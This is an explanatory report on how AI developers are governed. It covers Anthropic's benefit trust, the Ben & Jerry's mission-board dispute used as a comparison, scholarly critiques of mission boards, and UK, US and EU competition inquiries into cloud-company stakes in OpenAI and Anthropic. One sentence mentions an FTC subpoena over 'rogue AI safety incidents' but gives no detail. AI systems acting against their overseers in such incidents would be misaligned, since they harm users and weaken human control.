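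The filing states the limits of the trust's power more clearly than the 2023 announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not "expect" the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Popular AI reports that the filing explicitly denies them authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. The trustees can advise, but they rely on the directors they elect to turn that advice into decisions.

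Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of what the company says will be annual public reports on its mission, which is more than it had promised before and more than Delaware law requires. Anthropic judges itself against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the trustees add a commentary at the end. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Still, the report is the company's assessment of its own work, unlike the reviews by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

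### Protection from investors, or power for a few

The founders argue that without this structure, shareholders would push Anthropic to take risks with other people's safety. In the filing, they describe themselves as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A fund that owned a tenth of the company could not force them to release a model early, cut safety research or sell the business. If the founders keep their pledges, their votes will also no longer depend on how rich the company makes them. Events at OpenAI in 2023 give this argument some support, since a large investor's readiness to hire the staff helped force out its directors.

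The same terms also protect the founders from anyone who thinks they are making a mistake. Popular AI argues that the structure concentrates authority in a small group whose views on safety, access and acceptable use may shape Claude for years, and that shareholders and subscribers have little influence over that group. Shareholders can't remove the founders' directors. The trustees choose their own successors after notifying the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors for this role, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules.

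Which reading is more convincing depends on where a threat to the mission is likely to come from. Anthropic is well protected against a hostile buyer or impatient shareholders, but less so against its own founders, particularly if they come to believe that the mission requires moving faster than the trustees think is safe. The trustees could then replace their directors, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. But if Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

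The employees might therefore have the deciding vote in the most serious kind of dispute. They know the technology and may notice a safety problem before the trustees do, which could make them a better check than outside investors. But they also work for the founders, and many own stock whose value could fall if the trustees slowed the company down. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, so they would not need to threaten to resign, but any who left in protest for a competitor would lose their Class E shares and so their vote.

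## Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and whether a mission board can hold against investors

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are mission boards, bodies that investors do not choose and that can put a company's stated mission ahead of profit. Few companies with outside investors have had one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies Ben & Jerry's as the only other company to have had a mission board whose aims could conflict sharply with its investors' interests. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who has warned investors about OpenAI's structure, wrote the paper with Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there. The paper relies heavily on court filings, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

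### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. The company paid livable wages, opposed growth hormones in dairy cows and supported progressive causes. Its founders kept control through dual-class stock after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000 and, to get the deal, agreed to share control with an independent board.

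The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of the group requested it.

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance and operations | Unilever and its chief executive |
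| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" and worked with the chief executive |
| Licenses and other uses of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block a use it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity" |
| Charitable giving | The board |
| Everything else | Unilever and its chief executive |

The independent directors could therefore veto some decisions but could not direct the company's money or employees. This arrangement worked for two decades without open conflict, though the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

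### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. A new version of the license excluded the territories, but Zinger kept selling there. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they are.

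On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said it would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added that statement against the board's wishes, and the directors told NBC News that it did not reflect their position. If Fried and Reiter are right about Israeli law, the company could stop sales in the territories only by leaving Israel altogether.

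Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their powers. The 2000 agreement listed 11 social priorities, such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and required any new aims to be consistent with the company's historical mission, which its articles of incorporation call "nonpartisan". But the directors had at least an arguable case, because the same articles commit Ben & Jerry's to eliminating injustices in "international communities", and the agreement gave the board an explicit say over licenses.

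Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Gioino puts these holdings at almost $1 billion. He also reports that Unilever's market value fell by nearly $10 billion in a very short time, and by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

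Much of that loss probably had other causes. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the states' holdings were worth less than 1% of a company valued at about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter also note that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his departure during the dispute, but the Reuters headline they cite mentions a "GSK debacle" (Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drug company's consumer business) and the arrival of activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, but he was already buying Unilever shares because he thought the company was performing badly.

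### Unilever's override and the spin-off

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business outright. He received the rights to the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic, but not in English, and can now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

The board sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised another $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise help the farmers, for a total of at least $25 million. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients, two groups that supported boycotting Israel, and an arbitrator found its decision reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking public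 statements about Israel. It later added a complaint about a statement on Donald Trump.

Unilever also controlled funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity. In June 2025 it stopped paying the foundation about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. A year later the charity warned that it might not be able to continue operating, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. By then Ben & Jerry's had a new owner, which said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity.

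In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the new owner of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum immediately imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the board, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two with ties to Magnum and Unilever. The Ben & Jerry's side also accuses Magnum of changing the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

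The former directors challenged the new rules in court. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that he did so because the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still contest the eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reported that the judge acknowledged a tension in the agreement, which gave the board authority over parts of the business but limited its directors' power to sue.

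Within days, Ben & Jerry's added three independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum says the brand is thriving. Cohen sees the dispute as a test of whether Ben & Jerry's "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (quoted in Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

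In a paper published in May 2026, before the ruling, Fried and Reiter describe the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated", meaning that investors had no way to remove them. They acknowledge that Magnum removed some, but answer that this may have been illegal and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors could not be removed. The ruling still makes the board look weaker than they suggest. If the directors could not go to court for the company, their veto depended largely on the owner's willingness to respect it, and that willingness changed when the company's owner changed. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because two state attorneys general can go to court to defend its role.

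### Why a mission board might do too much

Founders who set up a mission board usually believe that their company should serve society as well as investors, that directors chosen by investors will not do this, and that independent people can represent society instead. Fried and Reiter doubt that independent people can do so. A company can encourage managers to pursue profit by paying them in shares, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much humanity has benefited. Investors also cannot dismiss the members of a fully insulated mission board, whom Fried and Reiter call "mission guardians" and describe as "agents without principals".

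Most critics expect such directors to give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter agree that they may, but think the directors may also act drastically because they do not bear the consequences of a mistake. In the worst case, the directors harm investors and defeat the mission as they themselves understand it. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". The Ben & Jerry's directors hurt Unilever to stop sales in the territories, but Zinger ended up with a permanent right to sell there.

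Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, at least partly over safety, and nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe as a result". They doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had been able to appoint and dismiss the directors.

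Since the 2025 restructuring, the holders of two-thirds of the OpenAI shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI's board in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter expect this power to have little effect, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choosing. They still think another crisis is unlikely soon, since the directors are new, competitors have caught up, and engineers could take a blocked project elsewhere. Their longer-term worry comes from Ben & Jerry's, where no one in 2000 expected the board to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

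#### The price of Anthropic's override clause

Anthropic's founders chose a design that Fried and Reiter consider safer, because a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust's powers. That should discourage trustees from doing anything most shareholders would consider unreasonable. The trust also had less power to begin with. Under the charter in spring 2026, certain decisions needed the support of either 61% of the directors or a particular director elected by investors. The trust's four of seven seats came to only 57%.

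The same threat can stop trustees from acting when they are right. Fried and Reiter admit that the override makes trustees more likely to do too little. But they think shareholders would hesitate to use it if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This assumes that shareholders would recognize the danger. The clause is most likely to do harm when trustees see a serious risk and shareholders, who would lose billions from a delay, sincerely do not.

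Another drawback, Fried told Gioino, is that managers and investors have to get the agreement of the trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" in a fast-moving business. He added that no one had yet tested the arrangement under pressure. Since Anthropic's listing in November, the founders and employees appear to control the override, so outside shareholders can no longer use it in the way Fried and Reiter had expected.

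### Why a mission board might do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues the opposite. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to explain why companies owned by many small shareholders tend to give up their social aims.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to scrap the company's pollution controls offers $110 a share. A shareholder with 50 shares would gain $500 by selling, and refusing would almost certainly not stop the takeover. So even people who would choose cleaner air if the decision were theirs alone may sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs have a reason to scrap the controls themselves before a bidder appears.

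OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of drift by limiting shareholders' power. But *Amoral Drift* argues that their employees and suppliers were a greater threat to the mission. Many of them own shares, so they benefit from rapid growth as investors do. Unlike an ordinary investor, they can also halt the company, because engineers can leave and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. The article calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

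Employees on a fixed salary usually have some reason to be cautious, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails, and the gain from a success would go mostly to the owners. Shares give employees part of that gain. AI engineers also have less to fear from failure than most workers, since other companies are eager to hire them. On this view, OpenAI's board lost in 2023 because the employees and Microsoft could destroy the company without casting a vote. The article's account of what happened is openly speculative and predates the 2026 testimony.

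It also finds a weakness in how people can enforce Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's lawyers said in 2023 that the company and large enough groups of its shareholders could sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue a trustee who damaged the business, but would have little reason to sue one who allowed a profitable but unsafe product.

One remedy would be to tie employees' pay to safety. For example, an engineer might receive more shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals and avoided accidents. Someone would have to define and measure those goals, and *Amoral Drift* suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be a more reliable judge than a company's own board. But some dangers might appear long after the engineer had received the shares.

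A company could also pay more of its staff and suppliers in cash, raised by selling bonds that convert into shares if it abandons its mission, which would reduce existing owners' stakes. But a leading AI developer spends so much that it would be hard to find enough investors willing to accept the low return on these bonds. The article concludes that if the public believes AI is seriously dangerous, it should not leave the problem to companies' own arrangements.

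### Weighing the two arguments

Both arguments use OpenAI's crisis as evidence, and both could be right, because a board may have enough legal power to start a fight but too little practical power to win it. But the remedies conflict. Fried and Reiter want shareholders to be able to remove a mission board, which would not reduce the leverage of employees and suppliers. It could even give those who own voting shares another way to pressure the board.

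Fried and Reiter study three companies, and they consider only two of the boards fully insulated. If such boards had a 50% chance of a crisis like these, there would still be a 25% chance that both had one. They don't claim that mission boards always fail, and they note that the one at Ben & Jerry's worked well enough for two decades.

Fried and Reiter's evidence that the boards defeated their own missions also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, the company would presumably have renewed Zinger's license and sales would have continued. The directors made those sales harder to stop, but they also obtained Unilever's promise of $25 million for causes they supported. This was a bad result for them, though not quite the reversal Fried and Reiter describe.

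At OpenAI, Altman would also have stayed if the directors had not acted. The main loss to safety was the departure of directors and researchers, and Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, so a researcher who continued safety work at another company could still serve it.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has drifted from its mission. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as capable. The trust did not prevent this change, but the change was a response to competition, which could push a developer in the same direction even if its staff owned no shares. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that when a company with a mission board gives up a profitable project for safety, a competitor without such a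 board can take it on. However, OpenAI's safety committee has formally requested delays, which is modest evidence that a mission board can sometimes slow a company down without causing a crisis.

### Companies that foundations own

Some companies have had both a controlling charity and stock market investors for decades. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in Hershey, the chocolate maker, and uses its income from the company to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and funds medical research. *Amoral Drift* cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen finding that companies owned by foundations are relatively profitable. Scholars also credit foundation ownership with helping companies resist short-term pressure for profit.

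Fried and Reiter don't think this should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey trustees need the company to make money because the school depends on it, so their mission and the other shareholders' interests mostly coincide. The OpenAI Foundation's mission may require it to stop a profitable model. Bodies with a social purpose also control Patagonia and Bosch, but those companies have no outside investors who could object.

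The OpenAI Foundation also depends on its shares in the company to pay for its grants, so it differs from Hershey less than it first appears. Fried and Reiter accept that this dependence may make the foundation's directors somewhat more attentive to profit.

The research on foundation-owned companies also suggests that a mission owner is more effective when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI has little of this separation, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *Amoral Drift* doubts that Anthropic's trustees will come to feel like owners, because they serve one-year terms and several have already left. However, trustees can serve again, and one of the original five has done so.

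## Antitrust inquiries into the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Competition authorities can order a cloud company and an AI developer to hand over contracts and internal emails, which few other outsiders can do. From late 2023, authorities in the United States, the UK and the European Union examined whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google had gained control over OpenAI or Anthropic, or had made deals that could harm competitors. None blocked a deal or found that anyone had broken the law, but they published evidence about the investors' influence that the companies had kept private.

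### The FTC's study

The FTC opened its study in January 2024 under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the agency demand written answers about a company's business, management and relations with other companies, even if it has no particular offense in mind. The agency may publish what it learns but must protect trade secrets, so the staff rarely named the company a document came from.

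In its orders, the FTC asked the five companies for their agreements, their reasons for making them, and anything they had told other governments. It also asked about the investor's part in decisions such as product launches and pricing, and about the likely effects on competition. According to an FTC blog post, investment in the three partnerships totaled more than $20 billion, and the publicly reported sums add up to $24.3 billion. FTC staff did not collect evidence from competitors or customers, and they did not judge whether the partnerships were harmful or illegal.

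#### Equity and consultation

The cloud companies' revenue shares extended to the developers' own direct sales, according to press reports cited by FTC staff. Some of the companies had also considered whether the cloud company might one day buy the developer outright, though others were less receptive.

The staff did not say which investors had consultation rights, but Amazon was probably one of them. The 2024 *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes Amazon's rights over Anthropic. Amazon could advise Anthropic on significant business issues. It had no vote on a sale of Anthropic, but it had a right to hear first about any potential change of control, in time to make a counteroffer.

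#### Exclusivity and parity

Besides Microsoft's exclusive supply deal with OpenAI, some partnerships included parity terms, which call for equal treatment. One cloud company said it had sought to get new models when the developer's own customers did, with the same features, and to have parity in prices, marketing and the pay of the developer's salespeople.

A developer could find it hard to leave its cloud provider even without an exclusive contract. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Moving again could have taken a similar effort, especially if OpenAI had come to rely on hardware that other clouds didn't offer.

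#### Sensitive information

The cloud companies learned a lot about developers that were also their competitors. One received weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that would show what computing equipment AI companies would need. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

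At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company called them "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

This closeness also gave the developers technical support, access to the cloud companies' business customers, and discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. The staff could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated discounts just as large.

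### How circular spending works

Circular spending, in which an investor's money returns to it as payment for cloud services, can reduce the net cost of the investor's stake. Suppose a cloud provider buys $1 billion of a developer's stock, and the developer agrees to spend $800 million of that on the provider's cloud, which costs the provider $500 million to supply. The provider pays out $1.5 billion and gets $800 million back, so the net cost of the stock is $700 million. The provider also reports $800 million of cloud revenue, which may look like ordinary customer demand even though its own investment paid for it.

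If the developer fails and the stock becomes worthless, the provider loses $700 million instead of $1 billion.

This advantage disappears if the provider's cloud is already full. Other customers would then have paid $800 million for the same computing power, so the developer's business adds no revenue, and the stock costs the full $1 billion. Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2024 that they had less AI computing capacity than customers wanted. At that time, circular spending probably helped the cloud companies more by guaranteeing them a large customer for years than by making the investments cheaper.

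According to press reports, Anthropic agreed to spend about as much on Amazon's and Google's clouds as the two companies had invested in it. It committed $4 billion over five years to Amazon's cloud, the same amount Amazon first invested, and at least $3 billion to Google's, when Google had invested $2.55 billion. A smaller cloud company might have offered better prices, but it could not have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic to win its business.

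OpenAI's spending has since become very important to Microsoft. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. But most of this money can no longer come from Microsoft's own investment. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, nearly three-quarters of the $13.75 billion Microsoft had reportedly invested by late 2024. The rest must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, so Microsoft's main danger is that a single customer, OpenAI, might run out of money.

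### Two commissioners' objections

Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study in January 2025 but objected to its fifth section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. The staff suggested there that cloud companies might limit other developers' access to chips, that developers might find it hard to switch cloud providers, and that investors might use confidential information to compete with the developers.

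Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, considered this to be speculation. The staff had studied only three partnerships for less than a year and had acknowledged that they could not assess the effects on competition. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the big technology firms' dominance, and he wanted the agency to make sure those firms did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers.

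Holyoak shared his objections but thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played a significant part in shaping AI. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she suggested that the agency also ask whether contracts between cloud companies and developers might include terms that restrict what users can say or read, which the study had not covered.

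President Donald Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman three days after the study appeared. There is no public sign that the study led to a case against any of the three partnerships. The agency's more recent interest in the developers has been about safety. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the FTC was investigating the potential dangers of AI companies' technology. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October for records on safety incidents.

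### When a minority stake counts as a merger

Buying part of a company can count as a merger, but jurisdictions differ on how much influence the buyer must gain. In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits stock purchases that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the buyer gains control, although it exempts purchases solely for investment. The European Commission can review a deal under its merger rules only if the deal causes a lasting change of control.

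UK law sets a lower bar for influence but adds other conditions. The CMA can review a completed deal only if three things are true:

- The two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", which can happen when one gains enough influence over the other.
- The target's UK revenue exceeds a threshold, which was £70 million in 2024, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
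- No more than four months have passed since the deal took place or the important facts about it came out, whichever was later.

If a deal meets these conditions, the CMA may review it, but must still assess whether the deal harms competition.

The lowest level of influence the CMA can review is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is legal control. An investor that moves from one level to the next creates a new merger that the CMA can review, even if it has not bought more shares.

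The CMA looks at votes and board seats, and at whether the company depends on the investor in other ways. Northgate, the invented cloud provider that stopped Harbor's new product by refusing to supply chips, had no votes or board seat at Harbor. Northgate might still have had material influence, because Harbor could not get chips elsewhere in time. It would not have had de facto control if Harbor had continued to make most of its own commercial decisions.

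### The UK decisions

The CMA examined all three partnerships and concluded each time that it had no power to review them as mergers, but for different reasons.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Why the CMA could not review the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
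| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence, and Anthropic's UK revenue was too small |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control, and it was too late to review the influence it gained in 2019 |

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its inquiry less than three weeks after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023. It investigated whether Microsoft's part in those events had given the company de facto control of OpenAI. After gathering evidence for almost 15 months, the CMA formally launched a merger inquiry on March 4, 2025 and announced its decision the next day.

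The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most detailed official account of Microsoft's influence, although the CMA blacked out much of the evidence at the companies' request. Until 2023, Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board but never used it. During the inquiry, Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019.

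OpenAI at first denied even this. In September 2024 it changed its position and told the CMA that Microsoft had power over five "critical inputs" to its business, giving examples of how Microsoft had used that power. OpenAI was then planning to restructure and needed Microsoft's consent, so it had a reason to want a regulator to worry about Microsoft. But the CMA also had internal documents from both companies, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

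Those documents showed that Microsoft's control over computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product using OpenAI's API. Microsoft's reply does not appear in the published text. A Microsoft executive later testified that Microsoft had never refused a request from OpenAI, but a company that depends on its investor may drop a plan before the investor refuses it.

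The CMA also wrote in its decision that neither company could make OpenAI's models [redacted]. The missing text may refer to a ban on publishing the models' weights, since the companies later changed their contract to allow some open-weight releases, but this is a guess.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors after they dismissed Altman. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. The CMA found that Microsoft's views on the new directors, which Altman passed to the board, were not decisive. The text messages made public in 2026 are broadly consistent with these findings.

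The CMA concluded for several reasons that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors in October 2024, made a deal with Apple, and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers. In January 2025 Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, which let OpenAI join a $100 billion data center project with other companies. The CMA gave particular weight to this change, which came six weeks before its decision. Microsoft had also given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board during the inquiry. The inquiry may not have caused either change, since the companies had commercial reasons to loosen their ties, but it gave Microsoft another reason to accept them.

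The CMA never examined whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI harmed competition. When Microsoft gained material influence in 2019, the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. The CMA decided that Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in early 2023 probably did not give it new influence. By the time the CMA opened an inquiry, the four-month window for investigating the 2019 change had long passed. Digital rights campaigners criticized the outcome, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

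#### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA's inquiry into Amazon ended sooner. Amazon had invested $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting stock, and it denied having any material influence over Anthropic. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA wrote that Amazon's consultation rights, its supply of computing power and its sale of Anthropic's models could in principle contribute to such influence. The CMA did not have to decide whether they did, because Anthropic's UK business was too small.

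Joel Bamford, head of mergers at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), wrote that Google had not gained the ability to materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, Computer Weekly reported. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA put particular weight on the fact that Anthropic's agreements with Google for computing power and distribution were not exclusive. Anthropic could buy from Amazon if Google became difficult, or from Google if Amazon did.

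Both decisions apply to the partnerships as they stood in 2024. Anthropic has since agreed to take far more computing capacity from both companies, and its revenue has grown many times over. The CMA could open a new inquiry if either company's influence over Anthropic increased enough, and Anthropic would be less likely to be too small to qualify for one.

### The European Commission

The European Commission began looking at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the Commission first had to establish "a change of control on a lasting basis". In June Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired such control. She said the Commission was "closing this chapter, but the story is not over", according to The Decoder.

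This is consistent with the CMA's decision, because Microsoft could have had what UK law calls material influence without the lasting control that the EU's merger rules require.

Vestager then turned to whether the exclusive terms in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI could harm competitors. The Commission can pursue this question without showing that Microsoft controls OpenAI. Such preliminary questions can lead to a formal investigation, and eventually to fines or an order to change a company's behavior (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft and OpenAI have since ended most of that exclusivity themselves, in contracts signed in 2025 and 2026.

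### Whether the partnerships increased competition

Microsoft said that its work with OpenAI had "fostered more AI innovation and competition" and left both companies independent. Amazon said that its investment in Anthropic was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

Google might have had fewer serious competitors if OpenAI and Anthropic had not partnered with cloud companies. Google could pay for its own AI research, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money and chips. One company told the FTC that only a few developers could build models much better than the existing ones, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to stay ahead. The CMA also accepted that such partnerships could help developers get scarce resources and bring products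 to market faster.

But the partnerships may have made it harder for anyone else to catch up. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Another document described how a few large customers, who received steep discounts, used a disproportionate share of the scarce chips. The FTC staff did not establish how much of the shortage the partnerships caused, and chips would have been scarce anyway.

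Most of the benefits came from the money and computing power, while many of the concerns are about the terms attached to them, such as exclusivity and access to confidential information. An authority could therefore restrict those terms without banning the investments, although the cloud companies might have invested less under such restrictions. Exclusivity, at least, does not seem to have been essential, since Amazon and Google both invested billions in Anthropic without it.

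### What merger law does not cover

The CMA described Microsoft's influence over OpenAI as high, and wrote that its decision was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise". Headlines saying that an authority had "cleared" a partnership could easily mislead readers.

The CMA asks who controls a developer's policy, meaning its commercial goals and behavior in the market. Its main worries about Microsoft were that Microsoft might keep competing cloud and software companies from using OpenAI's best models, and that Microsoft and OpenAI might compete less with each other. The CMA did not have to decide whether the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could still put the mission ahead of Microsoft's interests.

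Promoting competition can also conflict with safety. If Microsoft had pressed OpenAI to release a model before it had finished its safety tests, a competition authority would have had little reason to object, because customers would have had a new product sooner and competitors would have had to respond. But if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with each other to delay their riskiest models, the authorities might investigate them for collusion.

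## Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and hiring a company's staff instead of buying it

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Lawyers call this kind of deal a "reverse acquihire". It can give a large firm most of what it would get by buying a developer, usually without having to notify a competition authority first. Large technology firms have since made at least seven similar deals, the biggest worth about $20 billion.

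### Inflection and Pi

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Their stated aim was to create "a personal AI for everyone". In May 2023 Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot trained to be a sympathetic companion as well as a source of information. Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Pi would have its users' best interests at heart. He expected to charge for it eventually, because he thought a company would have less reason to sell its users' data or attention if they paid for the service.

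Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), and Microsoft was one of its investors. Inflection worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what it called "one of the largest computing clusters in the world". Its models did fairly well on standard tests, but its chatbot, Pi, never attracted many users. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the fullest official account of the company and the deal, found that Inflection had failed to increase its user numbers much or sustain them.

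### The agreements of March 2024

The deal had five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
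- Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on its use.
- Some of the engineers who had moved to Microsoft would help Inflection's new employees for a transition period.

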